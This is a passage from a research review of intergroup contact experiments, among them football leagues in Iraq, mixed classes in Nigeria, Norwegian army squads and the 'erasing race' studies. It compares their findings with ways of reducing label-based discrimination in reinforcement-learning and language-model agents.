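Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, studied Christians who had fled when the armed group Islamic State (ISIS) took over their part of Iraq in 2014. Many believed their Muslim neighbours had been complicit. Mousa invited amateur Christian teams in two northern cities to join two-month football leagues, and 42 of the roughly 45 teams in the area took part. She paired teams whose members felt they had a similar amount in common with Muslims, then gave each team three extra players. In each pair, one randomly chosen team received Muslims, whom ISIS had also displaced, and the other received more Christians.

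The table gives the difference between Christians on mixed teams and Christians on all-Christian teams, in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Muslims involved | When measured, after the league | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with Muslims at least once a week | Former teammates and other local players | 6 months | +49 |
| Voting for a Muslim to win a sportsmanship prize | Players on other teams | 2 weeks to 5 months | +26 |
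| Agreeing to join a mixed team next season | Future teammates | 2 weeks to 5 months | +13 |
| Attending a mixed dinner | Players, their families and friends | 3 weeks to 5 months | None detected |
| Using a voucher at a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul | Strangers | 1 to 4 months | None detected |
| Giving survey pay to a neutral charity instead of a Christian one | Strangers | 2 weeks to 5 months | None detected |

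Players could not vote for a teammate, so the voting result shows that their goodwill extended to Muslims on opposing teams. The training result partly reflects men who kept playing together, but 15 per cent of the mixed teams also recruited Muslims from other teams or the neighbourhood.

The effects on behaviour outside football were smaller, and Mousa could not distinguish them from zero. With a sample of a few hundred players, the study could have missed a small effect. But when she compared the two sets of outcomes directly in an exploratory analysis, the effect on football-related behaviour was larger by about 30 percentage points or more.

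One explanation Mousa considers is that some behaviors took more effort or risk than others. Using a voucher meant a 40-minute drive to a restaurant in a city that many players may have feared, whereas voting for a sportsmanlike player took a moment. This may explain the unused vouchers, but not the donations, because a player gave up the same dollar whichever organization he chose. The donations are still a weak test, though, because a man can prefer to support his own church without any ill will towards Muslims.

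Playing on mixed teams changed Christians' attitudes less than their behaviour towards fellow players. Christians on mixed teams were no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours than those on all-Christian teams, and no less likely to blame Muslim civilians for Christians' suffering. However, they scored 0.43 standard deviations higher on an index of national unity, mainly because they agreed more strongly that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups is arbitrary.

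The effects extended to strangers more clearly on mixed teams that reached the final. Winning had little effect on its own, so Mousa suggests that it may take an exceptionally good experience to overcome what people have learned from war. But the experiment did not randomize success. Mixed teams whose players got on unusually well may also have played better, so the friendships may have led to the success.

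The leagues in Iraq showed none of the harm from competition that Lowe found. Matches between mixed and all-Christian teams produced no more yellow and red cards than other matches, and players on the all-Christian teams did not become more prejudiced over time. This may be due to how Mousa composed the teams. Muslims made up only about a quarter of each mixed squad, and there were no all-Muslim teams, so no match was between a Christian team and a Muslim team. In Lowe's leagues, two single-caste teams could play each other, and in those matches players could identify their opponents by caste.

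The effects of contact sometimes reach strangers. Mousa lists a study of schools in Delhi, a place without armed conflict, as an exception to the usual pattern. In *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt* (2019), Gautam Rao studied wealthy pupils at private schools after a 2007 policy required many such schools to admit poor children. He compared schools and year groups that the policy had reached at different times, rather than assigning classmates himself. He also made use of the way some schools put pupils in study groups alphabetically by name.

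Wealthy pupils with poor classmates gave more to poor children they did not know in a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money with another. They were also less likely to discriminate when choosing teammates for a relay race with a cash prize, where favouring a wealthy child could mean picking the slower runner. Both results measure behaviour, and giving in the first cost the pupils money. Unlike the players in the Iraqi leagues, these pupils were young and had spent years together rather than weeks, so we cannot tell from the study which of these differences made the effect extend further to strangers.

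The effects of contact may depend on how many people someone meets as well as how long they spend together. *Learning About Outgroups* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), a field experiment in India described by VoxDev, compared meeting many members of another group with spending longer with just one. Meeting many people corrected false beliefs about the group, while getting to know one person built social and economic ties. Neither effect fully generalized to the wider group. Changing people's partners often may therefore give them a more accurate view of the other group but leave them with fewer friends in it.

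### Mixed classes and separate ones

The study of the Iraqi leagues compared mixed teams with teams of one religion. Scacco and Warren show why it is useful to add a third group, a control group. They worked in Kaduna, a Nigerian city where riots between Christians and Muslims had killed well over a thousand people in 2000, and where a river now largely separates the two communities. They sampled 849 men aged 18 to 25 from poor neighbourhoods with a history of violence, rather than relying on volunteers, who may be unusually open-minded. They invited 549 of the men to a free computer course and kept the other 300 as the control group.

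The course lasted 16 weeks, with four hours of classes a week. About a third of the men invited were in classes of a single religion and the rest in mixed classes. Within the mixed classes, the researchers randomly assigned each man a partner of his own or the other religion, and the two shared a laptop throughout the course. Nobody lectured the students about peace or told them the purpose of the study. They seem to have got on well. 69 per cent said they knew their partner very well, and 92 per cent had been in touch with him since the course ended.

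Neither a mixed class nor a partner of the other religion significantly reduced the men's prejudices. Four to six weeks after the course, the men rated how well words such as "honest" or "fanatical" described the other religion. They filled in their ratings privately and sealed them in an envelope with other answer sheets, some of them decoys, so they had little reason to give polite answers. The study was large enough to have a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect as big as the average in Pettigrew and Tropp's meta-analysis, so the null result is informative. The men also did not report more empathy with the other group or a better understanding of its customs.

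The researchers measured discrimination with two games played for real money. In a dictator game, each man divided 100 naira, about half a US dollar, between himself and another participant. In a destruction game, he could destroy 50-naira notes belonging to the other man and receive 10 naira for each one, so restraint cost him money. The men destroyed at least one note in 66 per cent of rounds. Each man saw only the other's first name, which in Kaduna reveals his religion, and whether he was a classmate.

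Men from mixed classes discriminated significantly less than men from single-religion classes, but not much less than the control group, who had taken no course. Most of the difference between the two types of class arose because men from single-religion classes discriminated more than the control group.

Invented figures can illustrate why a control group matters. Suppose men in the control group give 30 naira to their own religion and 25 to the other, a gap of 5. Men from single-religion classes give 33 and 23, a gap of 10, and men from mixed classes give 30 and 26, a gap of 4. Compared with the control group, 16 weeks in a single-religion class increased the gap by 5 naira, and the same time in a mixed class reduced it by 1. Without the control group, the 6-naira difference between the two kinds of class could be mistaken for a reduction in discrimination caused entirely by contact.

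Scacco and Warren conclude that mixed programmes may be worth having partly because they reduce the time people spend only with their own group. Single-religion classes also had a teacher of the same religion, which may have strengthened the effect, although adjusting for the teacher's religion where possible did not change the main results. The finding means that fixed, separate teams are not a neutral baseline for experiments on team assignment. If separation itself increases favouritism, comparing mixed teams only with separate ones will overstate what mixing adds.

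The games included classmates and other participants in the study, so the overall result combines known partners with strangers. It also counts everyone by the group they were assigned to, including the 16 per cent of invited men who never came to a class. If these men were unaffected, the effect on those who attended was about 1.2 times as large.

### How long the effects last

In a Norwegian army experiment that followed its participants for longer, the effects disappeared. Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth (2021), in *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?*, randomly assigned female recruits to some squads and not others. Men in the mixed squads lived and trained with women for the eight weeks of boot camp. At the end, they were 14 percentage points more likely than men in all-male squads to think that mixed teams perform at least as well as single-sex ones, and 8 points more likely to think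 couples should divide housework equally.

These attitudes, such as a man's view of housework, concerned women in general and not only those in his squad. Men from mixed squads were also more likely to choose military jobs with a higher proportion of women straight after boot camp. Six months later, however, their attitudes had become the same as those of the other men. After military service, they were no more likely to choose courses, occupations or workplaces with more women.

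In Iraq, by contrast, Mousa measured the largest difference after six months. The two results are compatible, because training together is itself contact. The effect in Iraq may have lasted because footballers who kept in touch with Muslim players went on having the experience that had changed their behaviour, whereas many recruits left their mixed squads when boot camp ended.

Scacco and Warren report that Carrell, Hoekstra and West (2015) also found a change in behaviour that outlasted the first assignment. The study used random variation in the racial make-up of first-year groups at the United States Air Force Academy. White men who had more contact with Black cadets were more likely to choose a Black roommate in their second year. Choosing a roommate is a larger commitment than answering a survey, but both cadets were still at the same academy and could have met during the first year.

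### Null and harmful results

Being near another group is not enough to produce these benefits. Mousa cites four studies in which physical exposure without conversation made prejudice worse. Scacco and Warren cite research from Jerusalem suggesting that more interaction can increase violence when tensions are high, though that evidence is observational. Both findings fit Allport's conditions, because passing strangers have no shared goal and people in a tense city may meet mainly as rivals.

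Other programmes do not change attitudes. In EGAP's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview published by a research network on governance, Jason Lyall and Yang-Yang Zhou say that a common type of economic programme had disappointing effects on attitudes towards migrants. They had thought it might worsen attitudes by raising fears of competition for work, and were relieved that it did not. A null result can therefore be good news for an organizer who has other reasons to bring groups together, though it is not evidence that contact reduces prejudice.

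Across the randomized experiments, contact most consistently improved how people treated acquaintances during a familiar activity. Its effects on attitudes varied. In Norway attitudes changed but the change later faded, in Nigeria they stayed the same although behaviour differed, and in Iraq they changed on only one of three indices. Attitude surveys are therefore a poor substitute for observing how people treat one another, and seeing people treat former teammates well is not enough to tell how they would treat strangers.

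The settings differ too much to say exactly what makes the effect of contact extend to strangers. The clearest case of it doing so comes from children who shared classrooms in peacetime, and the clearest failure comes from adults whom a war had recently displaced, so the two cases differ in age, length of contact and the history between the groups. Three of the studies also measured the effect mainly on one of the two groups: Mousa on Christians, Rao on wealthy pupils, and Dahl and colleagues on men.

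The effect on people who never took part is even less clear. Grady, Wolfe and colleagues (2023), in *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict*, point out that most studies examine only the people who had contact. Mousa did survey 121 local residents and found that those with more exposure to the leagues believed more strongly that divisions between groups are arbitrary. But residents chose whether to watch, so those who came may already have held that view.

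## Why contact generalizes or fails to, and how far the comparison with AI holds

The football leagues in Iraq changed how Christians treated Muslim players, but there was no detectable change in how they treated Muslim strangers. Psychologists have three main explanations for what makes goodwill spread from a few members of a group to the rest, and each leads to different advice about organizing contact. Some of this advice conflicts, and developers face a similar conflict when deciding whether to hide labels from an agent.

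### Three accounts of how contact generalizes

The psychologists Brewer and Miller argued in 1984 that people from different groups should meet as individuals, an approach called decategorization. They thought prejudice starts with sorting people into groups, so they wanted people to judge each other on personal information instead of group membership. *Intergroup Contact* (Dovidio, Gaertner and Kawakami, 2003) describes an experiment in which people worked on a task with members of another group. Those who had to get to know their partners developed more positive attitudes than those who concentrated on the task. They also felt more positive about other members of that group whom they had seen only on videotape.

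Gaertner and Dovidio instead recommend giving both groups a common identity, so that their members think of "we" rather than "us" and "them". Favouritism towards their own group then benefits the former outsiders too. A 1954 study by Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues fits this idea. They divided 22 boys at an American summer camp into two groups and had them compete until they were openly hostile. Bringing the groups together without competition often made things worse. Relations improved only after the boys had achieved several goals that required both groups to cooperate. However, a new shared identity may not have been the reason, because succeeding together can also make people like each other.

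Hewstone and Brown argued in 1986 that people should stay aware of each other's groups during contact, and that the groups should have different but complementary roles in a common task. This awareness lets people apply what they learn about one member to the others. *Sequential models of intergroup contact and social categorization* (Vezzali, Trifiletti and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Dutch students worked with a Turkish partner who was secretly helping the researchers. The students had a better opinion of Turkish people in general if the researchers had mentioned the partner's ethnicity, even if only in a break between tasks.

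### Why hiding groups can limit the benefit

Suppose Anna dislikes people from a neighbouring town and befriends Ben without learning that he comes from there. Not knowing may help the friendship, but then the friendship gives her no reason to change her mind about the town. If she does know, she may come to think better of other people from the town too. But she may instead decide that Ben is an exception, or take a quarrel with him as proof that she was right.

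According to Dovidio and colleagues, Miller later agreed with Hewstone and Brown that contact won't generalize if people don't recognize each other's groups. He added that signs of membership are nearly always present in real life, so people can usually get to know each other as individuals and still connect each other with their groups. Gaertner and Dovidio expect a similar trade-off with common identities. People who think only of the group they share may feel more liking for the members they meet, but their goodwill should generalize further if they also keep the original groups in mind.

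Vezzali and colleagues tested whether it matters if pupils focus first on their ethnic groups or on each other as individuals. They worked with 247 Italian pupils in 18 new high-school classes that also included immigrants. Some classes spent two weeks on activities about their ethnic groups and then two weeks on activities about each other as individuals. Others did this in the opposite order or combined the two, and control classes only wrote essays about their classmates. A week later, the pupils who had started with groups reported more and better contact with immigrants, more immigrant friends and less anxiety than the control pupils. Most of these differences remained six months later. The other two versions had few effects.

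A second experiment with another 247 pupils found weaker evidence of lasting benefits. The first experiment had only four or five classes per condition on average, so differences between classes may have influenced the results. The researchers also relied on pupils' reports about themselves and did not observe how the pupils treated immigrants.

### When race no longer shows who is allied with whom

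People may also rely less on a group marker when something else shows who is on whose side. *Can race be erased?* (Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides, 2001) proposed that people notice race because it has helped them predict alliances. Students saw photos of eight men from two rival basketball teams, along with 24 sentences from an argument between the teams. Each team had two Black and two white players.

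The students then took a surprise memory test in which they matched each sentence to its speaker. Their mistakes showed how they had sorted the speakers. For example, someone who remembers only that a Black player made a remark will tend to attribute it to another Black player.

For each sentence, one of the seven wrong answers shares both the speaker's team and his race, two share only his team, two share only his race, and two share neither. The researchers therefore halved the count for each kind of mistake that had two possible answers. To get a race score, they then subtracted the mistakes between races from the mistakes within a race. Someone who made 21 mistakes at random would choose the man of the same team and race about 3 times, and make about 6 mistakes of each other kind. After halving, all four counts are 3, so the race score is (3 + 3) − (3 + 3) = 0. Someone who remembered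 only race would make all 21 mistakes within the same race, about 7 within the team and 14 across teams. Their race score would be 7 + 7 = 14, and their team score, calculated the same way, would be 7 − 7 = 0.

The researchers converted these scores into an effect size, where 0 means no sorting and 1 is the maximum. When all the men wore the same colour, students could identify the teams only from what the men said, and sorted them more by race (0.67) than by team (0.31). When each team had its own shirt colour, sorting by team rose to 0.79 and sorting by race fell to 0.49. In a second test with photos of different men, team colours reduced sorting by race from 0.57 to 0.15, which was not significantly different from zero. The students had watched the argument for less than four minutes.

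Later studies found smaller effects. Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, ran a preregistered online replication with 463 people. The shirts again reduced sorting by race, but the effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.09, compared with 0.18 and 0.28 in the original experiments. Woodley of Menie, Heeney and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the “Erasing Race” Effect in the United States*, combined nine estimates from five studies and found an average of 0.137, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.085 to 0.188.

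Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis*, pointed out a more basic problem. The teams were racially mixed whether or not they had their own shirts, so the original experiment measured the effect of adding shirts, not the effect of race no longer predicting alliances. The correction for different kinds of mistake also biased the effect sizes. His new study of 396 students used a better correction and added a baseline in which the same people wore the same shirts but said nothing to suggest they belonged to teams. Other students saw men and women instead of Black and white players.

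| What students saw | Sorting by race | Sorting by sex |
|---|---|---|
| No teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Mixed soccer teams, shirt colours hidden in the memory test | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Mixed basketball teams, shirt colours hidden in the memory test | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Mixed basketball teams, shirt colours visible in the memory test | −0.07 | 0.62 |

Mixed teams reduced sorting by race much more than sorting by sex, so the students were not simply paying less attention to everything except teams. They hardly sorted people by shirt colour until the colours marked teams. The fall in sorting by race to about zero probably overstates the effect, because visible shirts let students match colours to sentences during the memory test. Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, found that peaceful cooperation could also reduce sorting by race, so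 rivalry is not essential.

All these experiments measured memory. They do not show whether someone who sorts people less by race also treats them more equally.

### When a meaningless marker starts to predict behaviour

Efferson, Lalive and Fehr (2008), in *The Coevolution of Cultural Groups and Ingroup Favoritism*, examined how an arbitrary marker acquires meaning. Ten players were in two hidden pools of five. In each of 80 rounds, every player chose an action, A or B, and a shape, triangle or circle. Two partners who both chose A earned 41 points each in one pool and 21 in the other, and these payoffs were reversed for B. Partners who chose different actions earned 1 point each. After everyone had chosen, one player from each pool moved to the other, and nobody knew who had moved. Players then asked for either a partner with the same shape or any partner from their pool.

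When players kept the shapes they had chosen, the shapes gradually came to predict actions, because players who did well tended to keep both their action and their shape. By the last five rounds, 87 per cent asked for a partner with the same shape. When the researchers reassigned the shapes at random in every round, only about half asked for one, as you would expect if players didn't care about shape.

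Players lost nothing by asking for a matching partner, so some might have preferred one even when shapes meant nothing. The researchers ran another experiment in which players had to give up 1 point to get a matching partner. When shapes could come to predict actions, 55 to 60 per cent of players still asked for a match in later rounds. Only 15 to 25 per cent did so when A and B were worth the same in both pools, or when players had to keep their first shape.

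This is close to a human version of label randomization, and it suggests that favouritism depends largely on whether a marker predicts behaviour. Randomization also removed useful information. Players in the first experiment averaged 20.8 points a round when shapes were random and 27.5 when they kept their shapes. But this was a coordination game, so the result doesn't show whether people would have exploited someone with the other shape.

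### Comparing contact with the training changes

The mixed basketball teams resemble team reshuffling in which agents keep their colours, because in both cases the old marker no longer identifies allies. But the basketball teams never changed, and the students in the original study ended up sorting people by team more strongly than they had sorted them by race. An agent might similarly switch from relying on colour to relying on whatever marks its current team. The game with permanent shapes is a closer match for reshuffling, because players kept their markers when they moved between pools. Few of those players sought partners with the same shape.

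Hiding labels resembles decategorization, except that developers can remove a label completely, while psychologists can only ask people to overlook it. *Reconsidering Categorization-Related Inferences from Multicultural and Colorblind Prejudice Reduction Interventions* reports two experiments in which people given a "colorblind" message sorted others by group about as much as people given a multicultural message. Brewer and Miller also wanted people to learn about one another as individuals. In the boat race, this would mean hiding the colours but leaving the badges, so that agents could still recognize who had rowed well.

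Hiding labels leaves nothing to carry over if the agent has never seen colours, because it has no low expectation of teal partners to correct. An agent that already expects them to defect is in Anna's position. Suppose it keeps a separate average cooperation rate for each label and has seen teal partners cooperate in 10 of 100 encounters. Another hundred good encounters with unlabelled partners leave the teal average at 0.1. If labels stay visible and teal partners now cooperate nine times in ten, 42 more encounters raise the average above one third, the threshold in the earlier stag hunt.

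An agent that avoids teal partners would not have these encounters, so developers may need to choose its partners during retraining. A neural network doesn't keep separate averages like these, so training with unlabelled partners may change how it responds to labelled ones.

Hewstone and Brown's advice to keep groups visible has no direct counterpart among the five training changes, and following it could teach an agent to rely on group markers. Psychologists may count it as a success if people think better of a whole group after meeting a few of its members, but an agent that trusts teal partners because most of them behave well is still relying on colour.

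A shared team reward resembles a common goal more than a common identity. The boys at the camp could stay friends after reaching their goals, but an agent that helps teammates only to raise a shared score has no reason to continue once the score is no longer shared. Its habits may persist anyway, as they did when Baker's agents kept cooperating after he stopped sharing their rewards. There may also be agents outside the team, however large it becomes.

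A mixed population gives an agent contact with other groups if it includes partners from them. Dovidio and colleagues report that contact reduces stereotyping more when people see the member they meet as typical of the group. This is a reason not to train an agent only with the friendliest partners from a group. Contact can also improve people's attitudes towards groups they have never met. *On the Generalization of Intergroup Contact*, by Meleady, Crisp and colleagues, calls this the secondary transfer effect. The equivalent for an agent would be to treat orange partners fairly after training only with purple and teal ones.

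### How people and agents differ

Contact between human groups works partly through emotion. Dovidio and colleagues explain that anxiety between groups strengthens stereotypes and hinders communication, and that reducing it is an important step towards better relations. Empathy can also help. In one experiment, people listened to an interview with someone who had AIDS or was homeless. Those who concentrated on the person's feelings later thought better of the whole group than those who concentrated on the facts. In a survey of more than 3,800 people in four European countries, those with friends in other groups were less prejudiced.

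Agents trained only to earn rewards in a game have no obvious counterpart to anxiety, empathy or friendship. They may avoid a group as anxious people do, but their reason is that they expect a lower reward. A programme that works for people by making them friends may therefore do nothing for these agents, and one that fails with people because they are nervous might work for agents. Language-model agents can write about fear and friendship, but this doesn't show that either affects whom they help.

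Developers also have much more control than psychologists. They can make a label exactly independent of behaviour and repeat the experience over millions of episodes, whereas the organizer of a football league can't control how well each player behaves. The students in the basketball experiments had about 19 years of experience with race before they saw a few minutes of mixed teams. They adjusted quickly, but an agent may not adjust as fast, because once its policy is frozen, it can adapt only through memory.

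People already have identities and opinions before they meet another group, while most agents trained by reinforcement learning start with neither. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that models of statistical discrimination like theirs leave out in-group favouritism and other causes of human discrimination. Preventing discrimination in reinforcement learning agents may therefore be easier than reducing it in people. Language models are trained on human text, so findings about people may apply to them more directly. But that text probably includes accounts of psychology experiments, and a model may reproduce a famous result because it was described in the training data.

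### Which predictions still need testing

The table compares predictions from psychology with the experiments on agents described in earlier sections. Other researchers may have tested some of the predictions that these experiments leave open.

| Prediction from psychology | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|
| A marker matters less when it predicts less | Supported by the boat race, but only for agents trained from scratch |
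| Hiding groups improves the encounter itself | Language-model agents showed little or no group bias when they could not see labels from the start |
| Goodwill formed while groups are hidden does not spread to the group | No test |
| People become less prejudiced when they know that a member of their own group has a friend in the other | Language-model agents copied their group's generosity to outsiders, but after repeated examples and without any friendship |
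| A common identity extends favouritism to former outsiders | Language-model agents favoured their new group after changing labels, but no experiment merged two groups |
| Contact spreads further when people see the members they meet as typical | No test |
| Contact with one group improves treatment of groups never met | No test of agents before and after such contact |

Researchers could test the disagreement about hiding groups fairly easily. They could train agents until they discriminate by colour, then train them further with partners whose behaviour is unrelated to colour. Only some agents would see the colours in this second stage. All of them would then meet unfamiliar partners with visible colours. If only the agents that had not seen colours in the second stage went back to discriminating, hiding the label would have failed to correct what they had learned about it.
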